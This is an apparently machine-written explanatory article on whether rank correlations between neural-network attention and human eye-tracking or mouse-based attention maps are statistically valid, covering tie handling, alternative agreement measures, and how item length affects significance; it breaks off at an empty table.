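# Are rank correlations between model attention and human attention statistically valid?

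## What is being correlated when a model's attention is compared with a person's?

Neural networks and people both rely on some parts of their input more than others when they summarise code, answer a question about a photograph or read a paragraph. Since the mid-2010s, researchers in machine learning, software engineering and the study of reading have compared the two. They record which words, code tokens or image regions people look at, compute how much the network uses each, and express the match as one number. This is usually Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (the same order).

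Researchers compare a model's attention with a person's because nobody can tell why a large network gave a particular output by looking at the billions of numbers inside it. If the network relied on the same parts of the input as a skilled person, people could describe its behaviour in familiar terms. A network that relied on other parts might be right for the wrong reason. That concern motivated *Thinking Like a Developer?*, a 2021 study of programmers and code models by Matteo Paltenghi and Michael Pradel.

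An *item* is one stimulus that both a person and a model work on, such as a sentence, a method in a program or an image. Its *units* are the parts that receive scores, such as words, tokens, patches or pixels. An *attention map* is the list of scores, one for each unit. Every comparison therefore starts from two lists of equal length, one from the person and one from the model. Researchers make many of the decisions that affect the result before computing a correlation.

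### Where people look

Eye-tracking is the usual source of human attention maps. The tracker records time-stamped screen coordinates, 2,000 times a second in a well-equipped laboratory. Software sorts these into fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot and the person takes in visual information, and saccades, the quick jumps between fixations, when the person takes in almost none. The software then draws a box around each word and assigns the fixations inside it to that word, which gives each word a fixation count and a total fixation duration. Both are zero for a word that the reader skips.

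Recording a person's attention requires judgement. Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading*, a survey of reading datasets, point out that setting the minimum fixation length to 50 milliseconds instead of 150 changes which fixations the software detects, and therefore the words' scores. Researchers also have to decide how much a person sees at one glance. Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022), in *Follow-up Attention*, tracked the eyes of 25 developers answering questions about code, and credited each fixation to every character within four columns and one line of it.

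Eye trackers are expensive to use on a large scale, so some studies use a mouse instead. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed about 800 online workers blurred photographs, each with a question, and had them sharpen the parts that were useful for answering it. They gathered nearly 60,000 maps this way. In the version that worked best, the workers already knew the answer and had to sharpen as few regions as would let somebody else give it. Such a map records which regions a person thought were needed, which is surely related to where that person would have looked, but is a different quantity.

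Paltenghi and Pradel applied the idea to code. Slides by Pradel (2023), also titled *Thinking Like a Developer?*, show an interface that blurs a whole method and briefly reveals tokens as the mouse or cursor passes over them. Paltenghi later moved to eye-tracking; *Follow-up Attention* argues that blurring forces programmers into unnatural behaviour and may bias how they explore code. Other researchers don't record behaviour but ask people to mark the important words, which typically gives a yes or no for each word and no finer ranking. The items tend to be short with all of these methods. Most studies of programmers have used a single function or method at a time, according to *Programmer Visual Attention During Context Aware Code Summarization* (2025), although programmers often need to look at other files for context in real work.

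### What a model uses

On the model's side, the most obvious score is the attention weight, where "attention" is a technical term. Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer updates its representation of a token by mixing in information from other tokens, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mixture. Each layer has several components called attention heads, which compute these weights in parallel. A model with L layers and H heads in each layer therefore produces L × H tables of weights for a single text, each with a row and a column for every token.

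An attention map needs one score per token, but researchers have not agreed on how to compute it from the attention tables. Paltenghi and colleagues averaged over all layers and heads, then scored each token by the mean weight it received from later tokens. As an alternative, they took the maximum over layers and heads. Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, used only the last layer of the transformer XLNet and kept the largest value in each token's list of weights. *Every word counts* (2022), a study of readers in several languages, used the first layer. All three papers call the result model attention, but their correlations are based on three different quantities.

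Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, because the model computes them anyway. Researchers dispute whether a large weight means that the token mattered to the output. Two other families of methods measure a token's effect on the output more directly. Gradient methods compute how much the output would change if the numbers that represent a token changed slightly. Perturbation methods hide parts of the input and record how the output changes. The best known perturbation method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The tokens are the players and the model's prediction is the payoff. A token's score is the difference its presence makes to the prediction, averaged over many combinations in which some of the other tokens are present and the rest are masked. SHAP does not need access to the model's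 internals, so researchers can apply it to proprietary systems.

A correlation with "model attention" is always a correlation with one particular score. In the user study in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), programmers often favoured model attention computed by perturbation. This doesn't show that perturbation is the right measure, because people can like an explanation that misdescribes the model. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the earlier studies of code and concluded that the answer depends heavily on the measure of model focus and on the task.

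### Bringing both to the same units

People look at words and models process fragments, so one of the maps, or both, must change shape before they can meet. Paltenghi and colleagues went down to single characters and split each token's weight equally among its characters. Li and colleagues went up, to the tokens of the abstract syntax tree, a representation of a program in which a variable name or a piece of quoted text is one element. For each fragment i of the code they added up the absolute SHAP scores over all tokens o of the generated summary,

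v(i) = Σₒ |v(i, o)|,

and then averaged v over the fragments that make up one syntax-tree token. With images the problem is resolution. Das and colleagues shrank both maps to a grid of 14 × 14, which leaves 196 units.

Many papers also divide each map by its total so that the scores sum to 1. This doesn't affect a rank correlation, because dividing every score by the same number preserves their order. Merging fragments can change the order, depending on whether the researcher averages or sums their scores. Suppose a variable name is split into three fragments that score 0.1 each, and an operator is a single fragment that scores 0.2. Averaging ranks the operator higher (0.2 against 0.1), while summing ranks the name higher (0.3 against 0.2). Papers tend to mention this choice only briefly, if at all.

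### From two maps to one number

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of two lists after ranks have replaced the values. The appendix of *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), a paper on explaining the internal representations of language models, gives the standard formula. If R(i) and S(i) are the ranks of unit i in the two maps, and R̄ and S̄ are the mean ranks, then

ρ = Σ (R(i) − R̄)(S(i) − S̄) / √( Σ (R(i) − R̄)² · Σ (S(i) − S̄)² ).

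When no two units in a map have the same score, this reduces to a form that one can work by hand, where d is the difference between a unit's two ranks and n is the number of units:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Rank correlation is suitable because the raw scores have no common scale. Fixations are measured in milliseconds, while attention weights are fractions. *CogAdapt* (2026), which compares code models with programmers' gaze and brain activity, justifies using Spearman for this reason. Das and colleagues chose rank correlation because a model's "temperature" setting can make the same attention map more peaked or more diffuse, and they wanted a score that this would not affect. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026) argues that programming tools often only have to decide whether to show something, and that the order of the words may be more useful for this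 than their exact scores.

An invented example shows the mechanics. Somebody reads the sentence "Nobody expected the bridge to collapse", and a model processes it too.

| Word | Fixation (ms) | Rank | Model weight | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 120 | 3 | .10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| expected | 300 | 5 | .25 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 1 | .05 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bridge | 210 | 4 | .30 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
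| to | 90 | 2 | .12 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| collapse | 400 | 6 | .18 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/210 = 0.71. Most of the disagreement comes from two words: the reader dwelt longest on "collapse", while the model gave most weight to "bridge". The size of the gaps plays no part. Had the reader spent four seconds on "collapse" instead of 400 milliseconds, ρ would be the same. (Real maps often contain ties, for instance between several skipped words, and then only the longer formula is exact.)

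The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as this one if the null hypothesis holds. For Spearman's ρ, the null hypothesis is that the two orders are unrelated, so each of the 720 possible ways to match six model ranks with six human ranks is equally likely. Forty-nine of them give a ρ of 0.71 or more and, by symmetry, another 49 give −0.71 or less. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 98/720, or about 0.14. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in one direction or the other, in about one in seven sentences of this length. The p-value is well above the customary threshold of 0.05, though in a longer sentence a smaller ρ would be enough to get below it.

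Sood and colleagues describe their p-value as "the likelihood that the null hypothesis will be rejected", but a p-value is neither that nor the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis here concerns only the order of six words in one sentence, for one reader and one model. It also treats every order as equally likely, which is doubtful for words in a sentence and more doubtful for neighbouring pixels. Even a tiny p-value would not show how well the model's attention would match this reader's on another sentence, or another reader's on this one.

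### How the recipe spread

In 2016, Das and colleagues compared human attention with that of models that answer questions about images. They ranked the units within each item by attention, correlated the human and model rankings, and averaged the correlations over items. They concluded that the models did not seem to attend to the same places as people. Sood and colleagues, who cite that work, extended the comparison to reading in 2020, using gaze data from 23 people reading film plots. They compared the attention maps using Kullback–Leibler divergence and used Spearman correlation only for a separate question about performance. A year later, *Thinking Like a Developer?* applied rank correlation to code, with 1,508 human attention maps from 91 participants. *Every word counts* applied it to reading, computing correlations by sentence for individual readers and then averaging them. Rank correlation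 had by then become a convention, and *Follow-up Attention* explains that it uses Spearman partly for consistency with the earlier study of code. Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel (2023) extended the wider comparison of human and model attention to program repair in *Where to Look When Repairing Code?*, and Kou and colleagues extended it to code generation. Das and colleagues had chosen rank correlation because it does not depend on scale, but that choice did not determine how to test the resulting correlations for significance.

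### Two studies and four sample sizes

Two later studies apply the same procedure in very different ways, and both are good test cases for the statistics. Li and colleagues asked whether language models that summarise code focus on the same tokens as programmers do. Twenty-seven programmers each read and summarised 24 or 25 Java methods while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, which produced 671 recordings. For each method, the researchers averaged fixation counts and fixation durations separately across its readers. They ran SHAP on 68 methods for six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 with two human-written summaries as examples, StarCoder, Code Llama and NeuralCodeSum, an early transformer for the task. This gave two human maps and six model maps for each method, and they computed Spearman's ρ and its p-value for each pair.

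In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) built captioning models for the comparison, each with an encoder that turns the image into features and a decoder that writes the text. They crossed two kinds of encoder (a convolutional network and a vision transformer) with two kinds of decoder (an LSTM, which is an older recurrent design, and a transformer) and trained all four combinations on the same captions. Forty-nine students looked at 200 photographs; 27 said what a person in the picture was paying attention to, and 22 described the scene. The researchers stretched the models' attention weights from a 14 × 14 grid to 256 × 256 pixels to match the human maps, the reverse of what Das and colleagues had done. They computed ρ for every viewer and image, averaged over images for each viewer, and then averaged over viewers.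 The LSTM decoders yield one map per image. The transformer decoders have 32 heads and yield one map per head, and the researchers used the head that agreed best with people, choosing it on some of the images and scoring it on the others.

"How large was the sample?" has four answers in studies like these.

| | Code summarisation study | Image captioning study |
|---|---|---|
| Units within an item | Syntax-tree tokens; the number varies from method to method | 65,536 pixels, stretched from 196 model values |
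| Items | 68 Java methods | 200 photographs |
| People | 27, averaged within each method | 49, kept separate (27 and 22 by task) |
| Models or heads | 6 models | 4 models; 32 heads in each of the two with transformer decoders |

The number of units is the n in the formula for ρ, and it affects the p-value of a single correlation. Adding a thousand tokens from one Java method would make the estimate for that method more precise, but it would not strengthen a claim about Java methods in general, which depends on the number of items. Similarly, a claim about programmers or viewers in general depends on the number of people. The number of models and heads limits how far a result extends to other models. More models and heads also give a researcher more correlations to compute and choose from.

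In some analyses, n is the number of items rather than units. Sood and colleagues used Spearman to correlate two numbers per document across 32 documents, so n was 32. *CogAdapt* includes an analysis across whole programs, which examines whether programs that produce stronger responses in people also produce stronger computation in the model. The formula is the same as in the six-word example, but the p-value applies to a different hypothesis.

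Human attention maps can also be averaged across people before they are correlated with a model's. If the 671 recordings of Li and colleagues were spread evenly over the 68 methods, each human map averages about ten programmers. Averaging removes much of the noise of individual readers, but the resulting correlation no longer reflects how much those ten disagreed. Christian and colleagues preserved that disagreement by correlating each viewer separately, which made the maps noisier and lowered the correlations for everyone. A ρ of 0.2 against one person therefore does not indicate the same degree of agreement as a ρ of 0.2 against the average of ten.

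## Is Spearman's ρ the right measure of agreement?

Spearman's ρ uses the order of the units' scores and ignores their size. It therefore cannot support a claim that a model concentrates on a few tokens as sharply as a programmer does, which depends on the size of the scores. Other measures use different information from the two attention maps, and the choice of measure sometimes changes which model appears closer to people.

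### Order and size

Kendall's τ also uses only the order, but it works through pairs of units. A pair is concordant if both maps score the same one of the two units higher, and discordant if they disagree. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, a study of how to evaluate machine-translation metrics, list six existing variants of τ that differ mainly in how they treat ties. The one in most general use is

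τ-b = (C − D) / √( (C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tₘ) ),

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, Tₕ is the number of pairs tied only in the human map and Tₘ the number tied only in the model's. The six words form 15 pairs, of which 11 are concordant and 4 discordant, so τ-b is 7/15, or 0.47. For the same data ρ is 0.71. Kendall's τ usually comes out lower than ρ, so a τ from one paper and a ρ from another are not comparable.

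Pearson's r uses the scores themselves. With h(i) and m(i) for the human and model scores of unit i, and h̄ and m̄ for their means,

r = Σ (h(i) − h̄)(m(i) − m̄) / √( Σ (h(i) − h̄)² · Σ (m(i) − m̄)² ).

Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-scoring units in each map. It is the number of units that appear in both sets, divided by k. For two unrelated orderings of n units, it averages k/n.

Jensen–Shannon divergence treats each map as a probability distribution, after dividing the scores by their total. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the divergence equals ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M). Identical maps score 0, and maps that put all their weight on different units score 1.

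The table shows all five measures for the six-word example, and again after two changes that don't affect the ranking of the words. In the first, the reader looks at "collapse" for four seconds. In the second, the model's weights are squared and rescaled to sum to 1, which is equivalent to halving its temperature.

| Measure | Original maps | Four seconds on "collapse" | Model weights squared |
|---|---|---|---|
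| Spearman's ρ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Kendall's τ-b | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Pearson's r | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is closer) | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

A single long fixation lowers Pearson's r from 0.66 to 0.13, and it may have occurred only because the reader lost track of the text's meaning. Outliers can also raise r. Deutsch and colleagues added one extreme point to a set of noisy scores and got a Pearson correlation of 0.99, compared with a Kendall correlation of 0.82.

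The main reason to prefer ranks is that nobody knows what shape the relationship between attention weights and fixation times should have. We don't know, for example, whether a person should look twice as long at a word with twice the attention weight. Pearson's r equals 1 only if the relationship is a rising straight line, while ρ equals 1 for any relationship that always rises. Squaring the weights makes the line a curve, and r falls to 0.54. The difference in units between fixations and attention weights is not in itself a good reason to prefer ranks, because r is the same in seconds as in milliseconds.

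Top-k overlap has its own problem, because the result depends on the choice of k. The reader's top two words are "collapse" and "expected" and the model's are "bridge" and "expected", so the overlap at k = 2 is 0.5. At k = 3 the two sets are identical and the overlap is 1.

### Words nobody looked at

Words or tokens that a person skips all tie at zero. The standard method is to give each one the average of the ranks the group occupies, so if four of six words tie at the bottom, each gets rank 2.5.

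The shortcut formula for ρ, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), is wrong for a map with ties. It assumes that each list contains every rank from 1 to n exactly once, so that the squared distances of the ranks from their mean add up to n(n² − 1)/12. Tied units share their average rank, which reduces that sum by (t³ − t)/12 for every group of t tied units. The shortcut still divides by the full amount, and its answer is too high when the maps are unrelated. For example, if a programmer looks at 4 of the 20 tokens in a short method, for four different lengths of time, and a model scores the tokens in an unrelated order, the true ρ is 0 but the shortcut gives 0.26. If one map is completely flat, the shortcut gives exactly 0.5 whatever the other map contains. The longer formula, the Pearson correlation of the ranks, gives 0/0, which correctly leaves ρ undefined because a flat map has no order to compare.

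Careless ranking code causes a similar error. A program that ranks a list by sorting it will often break ties by position, so that the first skipped word ranks below the second. Suppose a reader skips the first four words of a six-word sentence, looks briefly at the fifth and longer at the sixth. If a model also ranks the sixth word highest and the fifth second, it gets a ρ of 0.85 when the code averages tied ranks, however the model orders the first four words. When the code breaks ties by position, the same model gets anything from 0.43 to 1.00, depending on how it orders those four words.

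Even with correct code, ties in the human data limit how high ρ can be, because a model almost never gives two tokens exactly the same weight. In the last example, 0.85 is the highest ρ that a model without ties could reach for that reader. For the programmer who looked at 4 tokens of 20, the maximum is 0.70. So ρ can be lower for one item than for another just because people skipped a larger share of its tokens.

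Kendall's τ-b doesn't remove this limit. Deutsch and colleagues compare two sets of predictions for the same pattern, four zeros followed by 1 and 2. One set gives six different scores in the right order and gets a τ-b of 0.77. The other ties the four zeros correctly but swaps the last two, and gets 0.78. They argue that a correctly predicted tie deserves credit, and propose measuring the share of all pairs that a metric orders or ties correctly. On that measure the first set scores 0.60 and the second 0.93. Crediting ties makes sense for translations, where two zeros mean two translations without errors, but it is less convincing for reading. A person who skips both "the" and "to" has not judged them equally important, and may have read both with peripheral vision.

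Their warning about undefined correlations does apply to attention maps. The correlation is undefined when either list is constant, and in practice software drops such cases from the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one translation metric's scores to a few levels. Many of the difficult cases became constant and were dropped, so the metric's average correlation rose by a wide margin even though its predictions contained less information. Researchers who compare attention maps should report how many items had an undefined correlation.

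### Noise at the bottom of the ranking

Most of the tokens in a long item get very little attention from the model, and tiny differences decide their order. Rank correlation gives that order as much weight as the order of the top tokens. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) illustrate this in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two methods of explaining a model's prediction both put nearly all the importance on "great", scoring it 1.00 and 0.80. Both give the other six words between 0.01 and 0.06, but in opposite orders. Pearson's r is 0.99 and Kendall's τ is −0.43. Spearman's ρ works out at −0.25, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.04, so the two rank correlations indicate disagreement while the other two measures indicate close agreement.

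The problem grows with the length of the item. For example, two models might rank the tokens of a 100-token method. The first puts the ten tokens that programmers looked at most at the top, in the right order, and the other 90 in random order. Its expected ρ is 0.27. The second orders the other 90 perfectly but moves those ten to the bottom. Its ρ is 0.46. Anyone choosing by ρ would pick the second model, which misses all ten of the tokens programmers looked at most. Kendall's τ favors the second model even more, with 0.64 against an expected 0.19 for the first. Top-10 overlap favors the first model, with a score of 1 against 0 for the second.

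Human maps are also noisy among the lowest-ranked words. Whether a reader looks at a minor word for 90 or 110 milliseconds is largely chance, but the difference can move the word many ranks. Averaging over several readers reduces this noise and also breaks up ties, because one reader may look at a word that another skips.

### The dispute over rank correlation

Most of the argument about which correlation coefficient to use comes from research that compares explanation methods with one another. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained a model's output, they should rank the tokens much as gradient and perturbation methods do. They found that the rankings correlated weakly. They knew that the rankings of low-scoring tokens were noisy and suggested that comparing only the top k tokens might reduce the noise.

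*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with five newer explanation methods on two models, an LSTM and the small transformer DistilBERT, using 500 test examples from each of five datasets. For DistilBERT, the average Kendall's τ between attention and the other methods was between 0.05 and 0.27. The other methods hardly agreed with each other either. Two of them approximate the same quantity, SHAP, yet the τ between them was 0.04 to 0.18. In one sentence from a film review, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average τ across methods was 0.01.

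They concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention-based explanations. If the established methods don't agree with one another, none of them can serve as the standard for attention. Explanations that look alike can have unrelated rankings, as with "technically". There may also be no single correct ranking, since a person asked to rank every word of a sentence by importance often wouldn't know how. They didn't think top-k comparison solved the problem either, because there is no systematic way to set k across models and datasets.

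Jukić and colleagues wanted to keep the comparison but use a different coefficient. They computed Kendall's τ and Pearson's r for pairs of explanation methods on four datasets and found that r was consistently higher, which they took as a sign that trivial differences had lowered τ. Part of that gap is a difference of scale. For data that follow a bell curve in both variables, r equals sin(πτ/2), so a τ of 0.43 corresponds to an r of 0.63. For one pair of methods on their LSTM, they report a τ of 0.43 and an r of 0.64, almost the same value. On long film reviews, a τ of 0.29 would correspond to an r of 0.44, but they found 0.59. Importance scores don't follow a bell curve, so this is a rough check, but it suggests that noise among the lowest-ranked words matters in long texts and explains less of the gap in short ones. Neely and colleagues report that Spearman and Pearson correlations gave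 results similar to Kendall's, so changing the coefficient would not have improved the results for attention in their experiments.

The objection that there is no correct ranking is much weaker for comparisons with people. A human attention map is a record of what people did, and a researcher can ask whether a model's map resembles it without assuming that it is the right explanation of anything. Neely and colleagues even recommend having people judge whether explanations match human intuition. Their point that similar maps can have unrelated rankings still applies in full, and so does the disagreement among methods. If two approximations of SHAP rank the same tokens so differently, at most one of them can closely match a person's ranking.

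The one direct comparison of coefficients on reading data suggests that the choice between Spearman and Pearson matters little. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) used recordings of 12 people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. They averaged fixation times across the readers and correlated them with scores from three families of transformers, among other models. The two coefficients hardly differed, and they ranked the models in nearly the same order. The researchers took this as evidence of a linear relationship. That goes a little too far, because the coefficients can also be close when noise hides a curved relationship.

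The choice of correlation measure matters little for the maps in that study. The researchers used entropy to measure how evenly each map spread attention over the words. A perfectly even map would have an entropy of 4.09 bits. The human maps had about 3.4 bits, and the transformer maps that matched people best, which trace attention through all the layers, had about 3.5 to 3.6. No single word dominated in either set, and averaging over 12 readers had probably removed many of the ties from the human maps. The result could be different for a single reader's map, or for a model map with one dominant token like the *Rashomon* example.

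### Measures for images

Researchers who predict where people look in photographs have their own measures, and two of them ask only about the places people looked at. Normalised scanpath saliency, or NSS, rescales the model's map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then averages it over the fixated pixels:

NSS = (1/N) Σ (s(i) − μ)/σ,

where s(i) is the model's score at fixated pixel i, N is the number of fixated pixels, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the whole model map. Chance gives 0. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen fixated pixel has a higher model score than a randomly chosen pixel from the rest of the image. Chance gives 0.5. Both measures avoid the noise at the bottom of the human map, because they don't rank the pixels that people ignored. In exchange, the researcher has to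 decide what counts as fixated when the human map is a smooth heatmap. Christian and colleagues used the top 5% of pixels. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, used every pixel above a tenth of the maximum. An NSS from one paper is therefore not comparable with an NSS from the other.

Wang and Vallejo also show that the choice of measure can move a model from first place to last. They tracked the eyes of ten students looking at 33 photographs of streets, corridors and parks, and prompted four commercial models to predict where people would look. The models' maps are written predictions, not their internal attention. Gemini Pro came first on Pearson's r, NSS and AUC, but last on Kullback–Leibler divergence, where lower is better. It scored 2.75, while GPT-4o was best with 1.77. This divergence is Σ H log(H/A),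 with H for the human map and A for the model's, so it becomes very large when people looked at a spot to which the model gave almost nothing. Jensen–Shannon divergence penalizes such mismatches less, because it compares each map with the average of the two, which can't be near zero where either map is high.

### Nearly flat maps with the highest ρ

The image captioning study shows most clearly that ρ ignores how evenly attention is spread. Christian and colleagues measured how evenly each of their four models spread its attention over the 196 patches of an image, using entropy on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. The two models with LSTM decoders scored about 0.999, equivalent to attending equally to 195 of the 196 patches. At that entropy, the weight of a typical patch differs from the average by only about a tenth. People scored 0.55 and 0.62 on the two tasks, equivalent to 18 and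 26 patches. The models with transformer decoders were in between, at 91 to 148 patches.

Yet the LSTM models, whose maps were nearly flat, had the highest correlations with people. Their ρ was 0.21 to 0.24, compared with 0.12 to 0.20 for the transformer models. This can happen because ρ depends only on the order of the values, not on how much they differ. Christian and colleagues conclude that the LSTM models better matched where people looked, and the transformer models better matched how sharply people focused, which ρ does not measure.

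They suggest that diffuse maps may have an advantage because people's eyes also wander as they explore an image. Smoothness can raise ρ, but flatness alone can't, since pulling every weight towards the average leaves the order unchanged. The human heatmaps are smooth because the researchers spread each fixation over the surrounding pixels. Pixels that nobody looked at are therefore ranked by how close they are to the nearest fixations, except that those beyond the reach of the smoothing tie at zero. A model map that fades gradually around its peaks will match that order better than a jagged one with the same peaks.

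Christian and colleagues tested this by blurring the models' maps at eleven widths, choosing the best width for each model on some images and scoring the model on others. Blurring raised every model's score, by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the human upper bound (an estimate of how well people match one another). The four models kept their order, but the distances between them changed. When the task was to say what a person in the picture was attending to, the model with a convolutional encoder and an LSTM decoder led the one with a convolutional encoder and a transformer decoder by 15 points before blurring and 7 after. Part of the original gap therefore came from differences in how smooth the maps were.

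They also repeated the comparison with five other measures: Pearson's r, NSS, AUC, a version of AUC that discounts the general tendency to look near the middle, and histogram intersection, which is the overlap between the two maps when each sums to 1. Two encoders, two tasks and five measures gave 20 contrasts between an LSTM and a transformer decoder, and the LSTM scored higher in all 20. This is good evidence that noise at the bottom of the ranking did not produce the result, because NSS and both versions of AUC measure how well the model picks out the most-viewed 5% of pixels. It is weaker evidence about sharpness, because Pearson's r, NSS and both AUCs stay the same when a map is flattened evenly towards its average. Flatness therefore could not have lowered the LSTM models' scores in 16 of the 20 contrasts. It could have done so only in the four that used histogram intersection, which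 included both the smallest and the largest of the 20 effects.

### Choosing before the results are in

Results for source code also depend on the measure. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* reports four coefficients for three eye-tracking datasets, with a human reference that shows how well one programmer matches the others. On the dataset with professional Java programmers, the paper's new model scores above the human reference on Spearman's ρ (0.49 against 0.46) and Kendall's τ, but below it on Pearson's r (0.48 against 0.53) and cosine similarity, which is Pearson's r without subtracting the mean. On another dataset, an earlier model reaches 98% of the human reference by Spearman and 72% by Pearson. The new model was trained partly to maximise Pearson's r, so r is not a neutral measure of its performance. On that second dataset, adding this training goal raised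 r from 0.33 to 0.45 but ρ only from 0.46 to 0.47.

Researchers who see all the coefficients first can report whichever gives the most striking result, and readers of the published paper couldn't tell. Naming the main coefficient before computing any of them prevents this. Researchers also have to decide in advance how to treat ties, what value of k to use, what threshold counts as a fixated pixel and how much blurring to apply, since each of these can change a score as much as switching coefficients. They can still report the other measures as checks, as the captioning study did.

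Choosing ρ in advance doesn't make it a good measure. The model that ranked the ten most-viewed tokens last would still have scored 0.46. For a claim about the whole order, ρ with averaged ties is a reasonable default. A claim about the most important tokens needs top-k overlap or AUC, and a claim about how sharply attention is focused needs a divergence or a comparison of entropies.

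## How does the number of words or pixels in an item affect significance?

A Spearman's ρ of 0.3 is statistically significant in a Java method of 50 tokens but not in a sentence of 20 words, because chance alone produces larger correlations in short lists than in long ones. The significance of a correlation between two attention maps therefore depends on the length of the item as well as on the model and the person.

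### The smallest significant correlation

Most statistical software tests ρ by converting it into

t = ρ √( (n − 2) / (1 − ρ²) ),

where n is the number of units. If the two orders are unrelated, t approximately follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which looks like a normal bell curve with heavier tails. The correlation counts as significant when t lies further from zero than a threshold t\*. For a two-sided test at 0.05, t\* is 2.10 with 20 units and approaches 1.96 as n grows. Setting t equal to t\* and squaring both sides gives t\*²(1 − ρ²) = ρ²(n − 2). Solving for ρ gives the critical value, the smallest absolute correlation that counts as significant:

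ρ\* = t\* / √( n − 2 + t\*² ).

| Units | Typical item | Critical value of ρ | p-value when ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A sentence | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 50 | A short method | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 100 | A longer method | 0.20 | 0.046 |
| 196 | An image as a 14 × 14 grid | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 65,536 | An image as 256 × 256 pixels | 0.008 | below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ |

The critical value is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many words or pixels. This is why a ρ of 0.008 passes the test in the image while a ρ of 0.4 fails it in the sentence, although most researchers would be pleased with that much agreement between a model and a reader. With a ρ of 0.008, one map's ranks account for only 0.006% of the variation in the other's (ρ²).

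The formula is slightly too lenient for very short items. With six words, it gives a critical value of 0.81. But 42 of the 720 possible orders have a ρ of at least 0.83 or at most −0.83, so the exact p-value for 0.83 is 0.058, and the smallest significant ρ is 0.89. With five words, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant. With four words, no result can be significant, because even a perfect match has a p-value of 2/24, or 0.08.

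### Confidence intervals and power

A confidence interval shows how precisely the item pins down ρ, which a p-value doesn't. The usual method begins with the Fisher z transformation, z = arctanh(ρ), which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the sampling error is about the same everywhere. For Pearson's r and normally distributed data, the variance of z is about 1/(n − 3), the textbook formula from which *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient* (2014) starts. A common approximation for Spearman's ρ makes the variance 6% larger, which gives a standard error of √(1.06/(n − 3)). The 95% interval is then

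tanh( arctanh(ρ) ± 1.96 √(1.06/(n − 3)) ).

For a sentence of 20 words with a ρ of 0.40, z is 0.42 and its standard error is 0.25. The interval runs from −0.07 to 0.91 on the z scale, which converts back to −0.07 to 0.72 for ρ. The correlation is not significant, but the data are consistent with both no relation and a very strong one. For an image of 65,536 pixels with a ρ of 0.01, the same formula gives an interval from 0.002 to 0.018, so the correlation is significant but negligible.

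According to *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025), the transformation improves intervals and tests in small samples when the true correlation is close to −1 or 1. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) cautions that the standard interval assumes normally distributed inputs, and that its own data violate this assumption. Attention scores are rarely normally distributed either, and ranks never are, because they are evenly spaced from 1 to n. The interval for a single sentence is therefore only approximate.

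The same standard error gives the power of the test, which is the probability that it detects a real correlation of a given size. If the true ρ in a 20-word sentence is 0.4, z lies on average 1.7 standard errors from zero. It needs to lie 1.96 away to be significant, so the test succeeds only about 40% of the time. To raise the power to the customary 80%, an item needs about

n = 3 + 1.06 × ( (1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(ρ) )²

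units.

| True ρ | Units needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 830 |
| 0.2 | 206 |
| 0.3 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 21 |

Hardly any sentence has 90 words, let alone 206, so a researcher who tests sentences one by one will miss most true correlations of 0.2 or 0.3. Even if the true ρ between model and human attention were 0.4 in every sentence of a corpus, and each sentence had 20 words, fewer than half of the sentences would show a significant correlation.

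### Longer texts, more significant results

Published results show the same effect of length. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradient scores in a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. They computed Kendall's τ separately for each text, then reported the mean τ for each dataset and the fraction of texts in which τ was significant. The table shows results for five of their datasets, with a range where the values differed between the two classes of text.

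| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Mean τ | Significant texts |
|---|---|---|---|
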